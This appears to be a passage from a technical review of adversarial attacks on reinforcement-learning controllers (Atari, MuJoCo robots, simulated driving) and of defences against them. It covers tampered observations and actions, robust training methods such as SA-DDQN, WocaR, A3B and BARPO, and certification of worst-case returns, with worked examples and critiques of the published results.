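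## Testing controllers with tampered observations and actions

A robustness test measures how much tampering reduces a controller's return. The tester feeds the policy altered observations as if they were real, or alters its actions before they take effect, and compares the resulting return with the controller's return without tampering.

### What a test has to specify

The tester starts with a threat model aimed at one or more of the five targets that Wu and colleagues list. Some tests alter the environment itself, like the simulated line outages in the section on power grids. The limit on the perturbation's size is usually called epsilon. For images, usually no pixel may change by more than epsilon, which also keeps the perturbation's RMSE at or below epsilon.

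The attacker also needs a goal, such as causing any wrong action at the current step, minimizing the return over a whole game, or steering a robot to a chosen place. A controller can hold up well against attacks with one goal and badly against attacks with another.

Returns in different games aren't on the same scale, so Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, rescales the loss into an impact:

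I = (score without attack − score with attack) / (score without attack − lowest score)

Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21. If a controller normally scores 21 and an attack lowers its score to 7, the impact is 14/42, or 0.33. If the score falls to −21, the impact is 1. An impact near 1 proves that the controller has a weakness, but an impact near 0 is much weaker evidence that it is robust, because a better attack might have lowered the score further.

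In 2017, Sandy Huang and colleagues ran early tests of this kind on controllers for Atari games. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) credit them with the first systematic demonstration that such controllers are vulnerable. Huang's group used a method from image classification that computes the gradient once and shifts every input by the full epsilon, up or down according to the gradient's sign. Small perturbations substantially reduced the Atari scores of controllers produced by all three training methods. On the braking car, this method raises the speed reading and lowers the gap reading by the same amount, and the score of −2 reaches 0 at an epsilon of about 2.2.

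These attacks altered every screen and aimed only at the action of the moment. Later tests changed both of those features.

### Attacks at chosen moments

Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues, also in 2017, altered the screen only at important moments, and such infrequent interference is harder to notice. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this attack achieved high success rates with few perturbations.

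To pick the moments, the attacker needs a measure of how much a decision matters. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, use the gap between the best and the worst Q value:

ω(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

In the three-step driving example near the beginning, braking was worth about 0.8 and coasting about −6.7, so the gap was 7.5. On an empty road it would be close to 0. Sun and colleagues set a quota, such as a quarter of all steps, and attack when the present gap is among the largest so far and the quota isn't used up. (A similar gap can tell a controller when to call for a person, as the section on safety margins explains.)

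A timed test shows whether a controller's score depends on a few moments that someone could protect more carefully. But the gap includes the Q value of the worst action, which a trained controller rarely takes and so may estimate badly. Korkmaz points to earlier findings that controllers trained to withstand attacks have inaccurate Q values. If the gap is a poor guide to which moments matter, the attack comes at the wrong time and the controller looks safer than it is.

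### A decision process with an attacker in it

In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process, a formal model of attacks on observations. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem. It consists of states s, actions a, a reward R(s, a), a discount factor gamma, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action.

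The state-adversarial version adds a set B(s) for each state, containing every observation that the attacker may substitute when the true state is s. The attacker picks one of them, ŝ, and the controller acts on it. The world then carries on from the true state s, because the attacker has changed only the reading. The value of a fixed policy π under the worst possible attacker is

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

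where the second sum runs over the possible next states s′. The false reading ŝ appears only inside the policy, and the reward and the next state both depend on s.

The coasting car with a score of −2 was safe from an attacker who could shift the gap reading by at most 2 metres, because every reading in B(s) led to coasting. But the attacker may only have to wait until the car reaches a state where a false reading changes its action, or may be able to use an earlier false reading to bring it to one.

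### Why the worst step may not belong to the worst attack

Give the car a third action, changing lane, and suppose that it ought to coast. A false reading can make it brake or change lane instead. Braking costs 4 points of return at once, but it leaves the car on an open stretch of road where a second false reading can cost only 1 more. Changing lane costs 1 point and puts the car beside a lorry. An untampered controller would drive on safely from there, while a second false reading would cause a collision that costs 10. With a gamma of 0.9, the totals are:

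| The first false reading makes the car | Cost if the attack stops there | Cost with a second false reading |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 4 | 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.9 |
| Change lane | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |

An attacker who always forces the action with the lowest Q value chooses braking, because a Q value is the expected return if the controller follows its own policy undisturbed from the next step on. Braking causes less than half of the possible damage. An attacker who uses the formula for V(s) avoids this mistake because the value of the next state accounts for further tampering.

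Finding the worst sequence of perturbations is therefore a long-term planning problem, which reinforcement learning can solve as long as the controller's policy stays fixed. The attacker observes the true state, chooses a perturbation as its action, and receives the controller's reward with the sign reversed. The road and the fixed controller together form its environment. If the controller kept learning during the attack, this environment would keep changing, and the attacker might never settle on a good plan.

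Zhang and colleagues set up the problem this way in 2025 and named their learned attacker STAR. They also argue that an attacker should concentrate on the inputs that matter. In a demonstration with a simulated four-wheeled robot, perturbations spread evenly over all its sensor readings pushed it slightly off course, but it still reached its goal. When the same total perturbation went mainly into the front readings, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

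Their theory is less convincing. They give a necessary condition and a sufficient condition for an attack to succeed. Both use the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability under attack minus its probability without it. Each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so the sum as printed is always zero. The necessary condition then always holds, and the sufficient one holds only where the attack leaves the policy unchanged. The case for planning ahead doesn't depend on either condition.

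A learned attacker still gives only a lower estimate of the possible damage, because its training may fail.

### Tampering with commands

Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained attackers of this kind to alter the commands a controller sends to its motors. The controllers steered two simulated robots, a simple one and a car-like one with harder dynamics, towards randomly placed goals. The attacker added numbers to each command and earned reward for bringing the robot to a different goal. It had no access to the controller's weights, but it needed to practise for five million steps on a copy of the controller and its environment.

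False commands should be harder to exploit than false readings. If an attacker changes "brake" to "coast", the next accurate reading shows a smaller gap to the car ahead, and the controller commands "brake" again. False readings can hide the shrinking gap, so the controller doesn't respond to it.

The simple robot was nevertheless easy to hijack. Lee and colleagues trained five attackers for each robot in two versions. One version saw only the controller's commands and the distance to the attacker's goal, and the other also saw the sensor readings. They counted how often the robot reached each goal in an episode of 1,000 steps, placing a new pair of goals after every arrival:

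| Robot and attacker | Arrivals at the attacker's goal | Arrivals at its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, commands only | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Simple robot, commands and sensors | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Car, commands only | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| Car, commands and sensors | 1.5 | 3.6 |

In another of their tests, unattacked controllers reached their own goal about 11.5 times per episode, so the best attackers steered the simple robot about as efficiently as a controller normally does.

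The attackers with less information did better, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the sensor readings acted as noise during training. An attacker can always ignore extra readings, so the difference reflects how often training failed and doesn't show that the controller is safer when the attacker sees more. With the car, only one of the five better-informed attackers showed signs of learning, compared with two of the five with less information. A tester who had trained a single attacker could easily have declared the car robust.

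The researchers then trained 15 more controllers and attackers for the car and found that controllers which often gave the strongest possible command, in either direction, were harder to hijack. One likely reason is that an extreme command leaves the attacker less room to change it. Suppose commands run from −1 to 1 and the attacker can add or subtract up to 1. The attacker can turn a command of 0.2 into anything between −0.8 and 1. A command of 1 can only become something between 0 and 1, because the motor can't go beyond its limit, so the attacker can cancel the command but not reverse it. Lee and colleagues warn that switching between extremes wears out real machinery. They could also make some vulnerable controllers more robust by retraining them under attack, a defence the next section covers.

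### Controllers that look alike under random noise

Random noise is the easiest test to run, since it needs no gradients and no learned attacker. Smith and Ramamoorthy (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference In Service of Robustness in Robot Control*, showed that it can reveal little. They trained three controllers for a wheeled robot on a simulated oil platform. The controllers learned from a human operator's demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning, but the test works for any policy. Each controller took an overhead image of the robot's surroundings and predicted the robot's position at five moments over the next five seconds.

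Smith and Ramamoorthy tested three controllers, one trained on demonstrations with cones and barriers, one on demonstrations with only cones, and one on demonstrations without obstacles. They added random noise to the images and increased it until the predicted path changed by more than a set amount. The noise level needed to do this was about the same for all three controllers.

The counterfactual test used a generator trained to make small, realistic changes to a picture, such as opening a gap in a barrier or adding or removing cones, so that the controller would predict a path in a chosen direction. Over ten scenes, the controller trained on both kinds of obstacle needed the smallest changes and came close to the chosen paths. The one trained only on cones did about as well except in scenes with a barrier. The one trained without obstacles did worst in almost every scene, because changing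 the position of obstacles had little effect on its predictions.

In an attack test, a controller is fragile if a small amount of noise changes its output. Moving a barrier should change the output, so in that test a change is a good result. The controller trained without obstacles passed the noise test but would presumably have driven into barriers.

Smith and Ramamoorthy's combined score is hard to interpret because it adds the size of the change, the realism of the picture and the remaining path error, with weights chosen by hand. A generator that drew barriers poorly could also make a controller look worse than it is. Still, the ranking matches what each controller had learned, and the noise test did not show this ranking at all.

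### Brightness, blur and a slight tilt

Korkmaz tested Atari controllers by brightening or blurring the screens, shifting them by a pixel or two, tilting them by a few degrees, or adding compression artefacts. The same change applied to every screen, and choosing it required no access to the network. In real use, a knocked camera or low sun could have similar effects without an attacker.

Controllers with ordinary training did very badly. In Bank Heist, a gradient-based attack had an impact of 0.982, compared with 0.997 for tilting the screen by 1.4 degrees and 0.985 for shifting it one pixel in each direction. In James Bond, the gradient-based attack reached only 0.451, while a change in brightness and contrast reached 0.913. Most of the screens altered in these other ways were also closer to the originals than those from the gradient-based attack, according to a similarity measure meant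 to match human perception. Korkmaz calls the changes imperceptible. That seems overstated for the brightness and contrast change in Bank Heist, which multiplied each pixel's brightness by 1.2 and added 40, presumably on a 256-step scale, though a person could still have played the game.

Korkmaz then tested controllers trained to resist bounded perturbations, using either SA-DDQN (from Huan Zhang's group) or RADIAL. At the same settings, both kinds collapsed under most of the changes, as the ordinary controllers did. In Bank Heist, the tilt had an impact of at least 0.99 on all three kinds of controller.

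The paper's stronger claim, that ordinary training produces *more* robust controllers, rests on a further test that varied the strength of each change. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness ruined the specially trained controller's performance and had almost no effect on the ordinary one's. Training against perturbations within a size limit does not guarantee robustness to larger ones, and a change in brightness alters every pixel at once. Korkmaz offers an explanation based on spatial frequency, which is how finely a pattern varies across the image. Gradient-based attacks add fine detail, while changes in brightness affect broad areas, so training against these attacks doesn't necessarily help with brightness changes.

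But the claim is too general. Blurring had an impact of 0.983 on the ordinary Bank Heist controller and only 0.003 on the SA-DDQN one. In Pong, blurring also did less harm to both specially trained controllers than to the ordinary one. It is safer to conclude that resistance to one kind of change is weak evidence of resistance to another, so testing with only one kind of change can rank two controllers in the wrong order.

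### Changing what the picture shows

Bounded noise leaves the objects in an image where they are. Sun and colleagues argue that this makes some defences look better than they are, because a defence can often remove the noise and recover the true scene. Their attack, SHIFT, changes the scene itself. In a driving simulator, a car approaching a crossing should brake for a pedestrian ahead. One version, SHIFT-O, removes the pedestrian from the camera image and keeps the rest close to the real view. The other, SHIFT-I, sends a consistent series of false images in which the car has already passed the crossing.

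The images come from a diffusion model, a network that starts from noise and removes it step by step to form a picture. It learns from normal play what usually follows a given history. During an attack, the controller's own Q values steer the model towards images that lead to a bad action, and a separate network makes the result more realistic. The threat model assumes a powerful attacker who knows the policy and its defences and sees the true state at every step.

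Sun and colleagues compared their attack with older ones in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, in which an unattacked controller scored about 34. The table shows results against a controller with a denoising defence:

| Attack on every step | Score | Steps on which the action changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based, limit 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| Gradient-based, limit 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
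| Learned direction, limit 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| Tilt of one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| Shift of one pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

Raising the noise limit fifteenfold lowered the controller's return by only one more point. The tilt changed more actions than SHIFT-O did but lowered the return by fewer points, so counting changed actions is a poor substitute for measuring the return.

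The five defences in the study did little in Pong. Without an attack the score was 21, the maximum, and with SHIFT-O on every step the best-defended controller scored −14. In the shooting game Doom, with SHIFT-O on a quarter of the steps, the two controllers with denoising defences scored about 64 and 65, compared with 75 for an unattacked controller. These Doom scores don't fit the claim that SHIFT breaks all known defences. Results also varied widely between runs, and one average in Doom was −31 with a standard deviation of 206.

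The figures for attacks on a quarter of the steps also need careful reading, because SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I behave differently between attacks. SHIFT-O lets the controller see the true screen. SHIFT-I keeps sending invented screens so that the sequence stays consistent, but stops steering them towards bad actions. This probably explains why an undefended Freeway controller scored lower when SHIFT-I attacked a quarter of the steps (6.2) than when it attacked all of them (12.2), since the controller never saw the true screen in either case.

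An attack would ideally change the meaning of the scene, fit what the controller saw before, and stay close to the true state, but Sun and colleagues know of none that does all three well. When SHIFT-O removes a pedestrian, the pedestrian vanishes between one image and the next. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps but drifts so far from the true state that a single true reading would expose it. One of Sun and colleagues' measures of realism is partly circular, since it uses the same network that was used to make the images more realistic.

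SHIFT-O's image without the pedestrian would make a good counterfactual explanation because it shows that the car braked for someone on the crossing. Driving on is the correct response to that image, so robust training should not make the policy brake for it. A low score in this test may therefore reflect the reliance on one camera more than the quality of the policy. Adding a second sensor, or a check for people who suddenly vanish, would be a more natural remedy than robust training.

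These attacks are strong, but they don't show the worst case. SHIFT looks for an image that gives the current action a low Q value, so it can make the same mistake as the attacker who chose braking over the lane change.

### A common benchmark

Most research groups write their own attacks and choose their own limits, which makes their results hard to compare. RoAd-RL, a software library that Mohan and colleagues released in June 2026, puts the parts of a test into one standard procedure. They used it on six controllers, trained by three common methods (DQN, PPO and SAC) for Lunar Lander and a simulated highway. They tested each controller with one of three attacks or none, and one of seven defences or none, for a total of 192 configurations with 600 episodes each.

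For every configuration, they plotted the return against five values of epsilon from 0 to 0.05, then divided the area under the curve by the area for the same controller without attack or defence. If the return falls in a straight line from 200 to 100 over that range, the result is 0.75. Without defences, the results were:

| Controller | One gradient step | Ten smaller steps | Two inputs at a time |
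|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Highway, PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Mohan and colleagues warn against treating the PPO lander's apparent improvement under attack as robustness. The lander was barely better than random play, and small disturbances sometimes happened to help it. The ratio also exaggerates every change because it divides by the lander's low return, and it fell to −16.6 with one defence switched on.

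The DQN lander lost more return under a one-step gradient attack than under a ten-step one, although ten steps should make the attack stronger. Each of the ten steps changes an input by a tenth of epsilon, so the input changes by the full epsilon only if all ten steps go in the same direction, while the single step always changes it by the full epsilon. Both attacks are also designed to change the controller's current output rather than to reduce the return.

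The table's scores are hard to compare across training methods because the library limits perturbations differently. It limits the change to each input for controllers with discrete actions, such as DQN, but the L2 length of the whole perturbation for those with continuous actions, such as SAC. At an epsilon of 0.05, an attacker can change all 25 inputs of the DQN highway controller by 0.05 each. That perturbation has an L2 length of 0.25, five times the 0.05 allowed against the SAC controller. SAC's perfect scores on the highway may partly reflect this easier test, and the SAC lander's 0.59 looks worse because its test was also easier.

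Some defences did more harm than the attacks. A detector that replaces suspicious readings with earlier ones lowered the DQN lander's result from 0.79 to −2.02. Averaging the last three observations, which Mohan and colleagues single out as consistently strong, raised the SAC lander's worst result from 0.59 to 0.75. But it also cut the SAC highway controller's results from 1.00 to about 0.54, although the attacks alone had not harmed that controller.

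All three attacks use gradients, and the single-step attack is the one Huang's group used in 2017. The benchmark has no timed attacks, learned attackers or altered scenes, so a good result rules out only a narrow class of weaknesses.

The PPO highway controller scored 1.000 in every published combination, even with the two defences that ruined the SAC controller's driving. A policy that gave the same command whatever it observed would get the same result. The robot controller similarly tolerated noise because it had never learned to detect obstacles. A tester could check whether the PPO controller ignores its observations by placing a stopped car directly ahead and seeing whether it reacts.

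## Training and certifying controllers against tampering

A useful defence makes the policy less sensitive to tampering but keeps it sensitive to real changes on the road, because a controller that ignores its observations can't drive. Most defences change how the controller is trained. Some penalise it for acting differently on similar observations, some train it against a learned attacker, and others maximise its worst-case return under attack. Certification comes after training and calculates an upper limit on the harm that any attack allowed by the threat model could do.

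### Penalising changes of action

Huan Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the state-adversarial decision process, also built a defence on it. For each observation s, training searches the permitted readings for the one that changes the policy's action probabilities most, and adds the size of that change to the loss. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, write the penalty as

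L = max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

where B(s) is again the set of readings that the attacker may substitute, and D measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The gradient penalty behind adversarial explanations flattens the output at the observation itself, while this one also checks the surroundings.

For controllers that choose by Q value, the penalty is the largest lead another action can gain over the preferred one. In the braking example, a 2-metre shift in the gap reading can change the action at a score of −0.5 but not at −2, so the penalty is higher at −0.5. Training can lower the penalty by giving the gap less weight, or by moving the Q values of braking and coasting further apart than they should be.

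Korkmaz's *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* describes how another method, RADIAL, refines this. It multiplies each possible overlap between two actions' Q values by how much worse the second action is, so a swap between equally good actions adds no penalty. RADIAL needs limits on the Q values over the whole of B(s), and it gets them by calculating the range of each unit in the network, layer by layer. If the speed reading can be off by 1 and the gap by 2, the coasting car's score lies between −3.3 and −0.7. Such limits are exact for a weighted sum but usually too wide for a deep network, because the calculation ignores that many units can't reach their extremes together.

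Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, argue that such penalties make successful attacks rarer but no less harmful. When a controller has thousands of inputs, training can't make its action the same for every nearby reading, and the penalty doesn't depend on the consequences of a wrong action.

### Training for the worst case

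Training against a learned attacker accounts for later steps. SA-ATLA first trains the attacker against a frozen controller, then trains the controller on episodes in which the attacker alters the controller's observations, and repeats the cycle. An attacker that has to produce a whole false observation learns slowly when observations are large. In PA-ATLA, the attacker only picks a target action, and a gradient step finds an observation that pushes the controller towards that action.

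Training a controller with a second agent roughly doubles the computation, according to Andam and colleagues. Belaire and colleagues add that controllers trained this way often remain vulnerable to attackers unlike those they faced in training.

WocaR replaces the attacker with an extra network that estimates worst-case Q values. Its training target is

y = r + γ min Q_wc(s′, a)

where the minimum runs over the actions that an attacker could provoke in the next state s′. In the earlier lane-change example, this raises the cost of pulling in beside the lorry from 1 point to 10, because it allows for the second false reading.

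Haoran Li and colleagues asked in 2024 what the best possible policy would be under such attacks. The robust Bellman operator in their paper, as Korkmaz gives it, turns one estimate of the Q values into the next:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E [ min over ŝ′ in B(s′) of Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(ŝ′, a′)) ]

From the inside outwards, the parts are:

- argmaxₐ′ Q(ŝ′, a′) is the action that looks best to the controller when it receives the false reading ŝ′.
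- Q(s′, …) is the value of that action in the true state s′.
- The minimum lets the attacker choose the reading that leads to the least valuable action.
- E averages over the possible next states. The reward r and the discount gamma work as in ordinary Q-learning.

Suppose braking is worth 0.8 in the next state, coasting is worth −6.7, and the current step earns 0.5. With a gamma of 0.9, the ordinary target is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.22. If some permitted reading would make the car coast, the robust target is 0.5 + 0.9 × (−6.7) = −5.53.

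Zhang's group showed that a policy that is best against attack in every state may not exist. Li's group proved that if the attacker can use only readings that leave the optimal action unchanged, such a policy does exist and is also the best policy without attacks. In the group's later paper, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) say that this makes optimality and robustness compatible in most practical tasks. But the condition excludes every false reading for which a different action would be correct, and those are the readings an attacker would most like to send to a car near its braking point.

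If the ordinary optimum is already robust, the vulnerability must come from errors in the network's approximation of it. Li's group therefore trained on the largest error near each observation instead of the average error, since an attacker needs only one bad reading. In the published scores, which Belaire and colleagues reproduce, a gradient attack with a limit of 0.02 lowered the score from 1,349 to 1,347 in Bank Heist and from 49,700 to 43,286 in Road Runner. Other methods in the same comparison faced a limit five times as large.

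### Counterfactual error

At the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Belaire and colleagues proposed training controllers to reduce what they call adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE). "Counterfactual" here refers to a comparison between the return without tampering and the return with it. The error does not explain any of the controller's decisions.

Their starting point is that tampering hides the true state. A car that reads a gap of 30 metres, under an attacker who can shift the reading by 2, knows only that the gap is between 28 and 32. A belief b assigns a probability to each possible true state. The error is

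ACoE = V(s_o) − U(b)

V(s_o) is the return the policy would earn if the observation s_o were true and nobody tampered later. U(b) is the policy's expected return under attack, given the belief b.

Computing U exactly requires the probabilities of every transition in the environment, which a learning controller doesn't have. Belaire and colleagues therefore minimise a surrogate, the cumulative error delta (here not a perturbation):

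δ(s_o, b) = R(s_o, a) − R(b, a) + γ E [δ(s_o′, b′)]

R(s_o, a) is the reward that action a would earn if the reading were true, and R(b, a) is its average reward over the belief. Suppose coasting would earn 0.5 if the reading were true, but the belief leaves a 10 per cent chance that the car is close enough to collide, which would give a reward of −9.5. The average is then −0.5, and coasting adds 1.0 to the error at this step. If braking earns 0.3 in every case, it adds nothing. The controller picks the action with the highest Q − λδ, where δ is the error and λ is its weight, so it chooses coasting over braking only if coasting's Q is higher by a margin that grows with the risk.

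They prove that the surrogate differs from the true error by at most γKΞ/(1 − γ). K is the highest value of any state, and Ξ, which lies between 0 and 1, limits the difference between the next states predicted from the reading and the observations that arrive under attack. This bound is usually too loose to help. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, K can reach 100 and the bound is 9,900 × Ξ, although no return can exceed 100. In a deterministic simulator, an attacker who shifts every reading even slightly makes Ξ equal to 1. A second version in the appendix handles small shifts better because it measures how far the readings move, but it too grows by a factor of 99 at this γ.

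The belief also needs an approximation. The better of the two that the researchers tried, A3B, scores each nearby state s by how well the reading would serve an attacker there:

z(s) = (change in action probabilities from showing s_o) / (change from the strongest attack on s)

A possible true state s gets a low score z(s) if a much more disruptive reading than the one received was available in that state, because an attacker would probably have sent the more disruptive reading. The belief in s is proportional to e^z(s).

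This belief implements the idea behind it only crudely. If the search found the strongest attack, the score lies between 0 and 1, so the most suspicious state gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the least suspicious. The reading itself always scores 0, so the possibility that nobody tampered with it gets the lowest weight. Belaire and colleagues criticise game-theoretic defences for assuming that an attacker is always present, but their own belief comes close to the same assumption. This may do little harm because training also maximises the return without attacks.

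The experiments covered Atari games, simulated driving, and MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the controllers make robots run or hop. These are average scores with and without a ten-step gradient attack:

| Task | Ordinary controller | Ordinary, attacked | A3B | A3B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4,128 | 128 | 3,766 | 3,465 |
| Walker2d | 5,002 | 730 | 5,341 | 5,292 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,794 | −27 | 5,538 | 5,110 |
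| Ant | 5,620 | 1,844 | 5,580 | 4,418 |
| Pong | 21 | −19 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 29 | 2 | 33.2 | 31.1 |
| Road Runner | 42,970 | 10,003 | 44,290 | 42,645 |
| Highway driving | 24.8 | 15.2 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| Merging traffic | 14.9 | 10.4 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

A3B lost almost no performance when there was no attack, except in Hopper. Its highway score of 22.6 has a standard deviation of 14.1, so its lead over the best earlier method, which scored 20.0, is uncertain. Some older defences made the highway controller more vulnerable. Under an attack that maximises the change in action probabilities, RADIAL scored 2.4 and WocaR 6.2, while the ordinary controller scored 13.6.

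PA-AD, a learned attacker that plans ahead, did more damage. It reduced A3B's scores to 4,478 on HalfCheetah, 4,931 on Walker2d, 2,580 on Hopper and 3,205 on Ant. A rival method, Protected, beat A3B on the last three, with 5,803, 2,896 and 4,312. Protected trains a set of policies and shifts between them over as many as 800 complete episodes under attack. Belaire and colleagues leave it out when they mark the best scores because a car can't learn from 800 crashes, which is a fair reason for driving. But they are wrong that A3B beats even the adapted version everywhere except on Ant, since Protected was also ahead on Walker2d under one of the simpler attacks.

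The results also need independent confirmation. Andam and colleagues, who were promoting a competing method, left this one out of their September 2026 comparison because it had not converged after 2 million training steps. They also found that the settings that make a learned attacker strong against one controller often make it weak against another. They used 2,328 learned attackers per controller, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200. Any controller tested against only a few may look robust because nobody tuned the attack against it.

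### Why the strongest attacker is a poor teacher

Training a controller for the worst case can lower its return when there is no attack. In December 2025, Li and colleagues compared MuJoCo controllers trained normally with controllers trained to maximise return under the strongest attacker that training could find. Without attacks, the second set's return was lower by 32 per cent on Hopper, 56 per cent on Walker2d, 72 per cent on HalfCheetah and 68 per cent on Ant. Training for the worst case should cause no such loss if the best policy without attacks is also the best under attack.

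One explanation for these poor results is the way training searches for a policy. Training starts from some policy and repeatedly changes it to increase its return. When the objective becomes the return under the strongest attack, fragile policies score much lower, while robust ones score about the same. The best policy still exists, but many routes to it now pass through lower-scoring policies, so training stops at a robust policy with a low return. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training got stuck at a poor solution from about a third of the starting policies.

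Their remedy, BARPO, weakens the attacker. It looks for the reading that changes the action probabilities most, without asking whether the change lowers the return. The search is the same as in the penalty from Zhang's group, but here the controller has to act on the altered reading and learns from what follows. BARPO also mixes in some ordinary training. Each cell below gives the return without attack, then the return under the most damaging of six attacks:

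| Robot | Ordinary | Strongest attacker | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

The Ant controller trained against the strongest attacker lost only about 4 per cent of its return under attack, but its return was low to begin with. BARPO lost 44 per cent and still had a much higher return under attack. Most of BARPO's gain came from training against a weaker attacker. Even without the ordinary training mixed in, it raised the unattacked return by 75 to 156 per cent over training against the strongest attacker.

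These scores can't be compared with those for A3B. Under the PA-AD attack on HalfCheetah, WocaR scored 4,148 in the tests by Belaire and colleagues but 2,498 in these tests. The two groups each trained their own attackers and may have allowed perturbations of different sizes.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also weaken the attacker, but by a different amount in each situation. Their example is a robot on a narrow bridge. On open ground it can recover from almost any false reading, while on the bridge the same attack makes the task impossible and leaves nothing to learn from. They therefore require that the best policy adapted to the attack can still earn at least

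Q_worst + α (Q_normal − Q_worst)

Q_normal is the best return achievable without an attack, Q_worst is the best return achievable under the strongest attack, and alpha is the fraction of the difference between them that an attack must preserve. If Q_normal is 100, Q_worst is 20 and alpha is 0.6, a return of 20 + 0.6 × (100 − 20) = 68 must still be achievable under the attack.

The controller's caution also depends on α. Roughly, the controller switches to a safer route when the gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in normal conditions. When α is 0.6, that ratio is 1.5, so a detour that loses 10 points in normal conditions has to gain more than 15 in the worst case.

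The best adapted policy isn't available during training, so Schott and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the controller instead. An extra network predicts the return for each attack size. During training, they try 40 sizes to find the largest one that keeps the return high enough, then draw the actual size at random, usually below that limit and occasionally above it.

A HalfCheetah controller was fine-tuned for 30 million steps and tested across a range of attack sizes. Values of alpha from 0.3 to 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Controllers trained at one fixed attack size resisted that size but did worse at others. Training at random sizes gave broader protection, but the controller with an alpha of 0.6 earned more reward at every size tested, including zero. The evidence is thin because it covers only one robot, three training runs per setting, and tampering with observations.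 The comparison also slightly favors 0.6 because that value was chosen for its test results.

Two groups have now found, by different routes, that a milder attacker trains a better controller. Neither tested this outside simulated robots.

### What a certificate proves

The scores so far depend on which attacks were tried, whereas certification gives a proof that covers every permitted attack. CARRL, an early example from 2020, calculates the lowest Q value each action could have over all permitted true states and takes the action with the highest minimum. CROP, from 2022, can certify that the action won't change within a certain distance of an observation. Guaranteeing each action separately doesn't establish how much return an attack could destroy over an episode, a problem that later methods address directly.

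Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend these methods to people who care about bad outcomes more than the average. Published in September, the paper certifies a lower bound on

(1/β) log E [exp(β × return)]

with β below 0. The more negative β is, the more the worst outcomes count. Suppose that a controller earns 100 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. Its average is 90, but with a β of −0.1 this measure gives only 23. Since the measure never exceeds the average, a lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the average return.

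The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The certificate covers a smoothed controller, which adds Gaussian noise to each observation before acting. It doesn't cover the original.
- The attacker alters observations only, and the true state follows its normal course.
- The attacker has one budget for the whole episode, measured by an Lp length with p finite.
- Episodes have a fixed maximum length and rewards are bounded.

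The attacks described earlier limit each step separately, while the certificate uses a single budget for all steps together. Shifting all 25 inputs of a highway controller by 0.05 takes an L2 budget of 0.25 for one step and 2.5 for a hundred steps. A certificate for a budget of 0.25 therefore does not cover an attacker who makes this shift throughout the drive.

Noise makes the proof possible because a small shift in a noisy reading is hard to tell from the noise. The set of episode distributions that the attacker could cause is too complicated to search, so Tong Li and colleagues search a larger, simpler set that contains all distributions within a certain statistical distance of the normal one. The minimum over the larger set can't be higher than the true minimum, so the bound is valid. But it can be much too low, because the larger set includes distributions that no tampering could produce.

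In 2021 Kumar and colleagues showed that, for their smoothing method, the worst-case attacker uses its whole budget on the first input. For a task that ends in success or failure, a success rate of p therefore gives a guaranteed success rate under attack of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ε is the budget and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A 90 per cent success rate becomes a guarantee of 61 per cent when the budget equals σ, and 24 per cent when it is twice σ. To guarantee even 61 per cent against the highway attacker, the noise would need a standard deviation of 2.5, which is fifty times the attacker's own shift per input and would probably obscure the readings. The guarantee must hold for any task with that success rate, even one whose outcome depends entirely on the first reading, so a car that can correct itself later would probably do better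 than the guarantee.

Running strong attacks on a smoothed controller can show how loose its certified bound is, because the true worst-case return lies between that bound and the lowest return an attack achieves.

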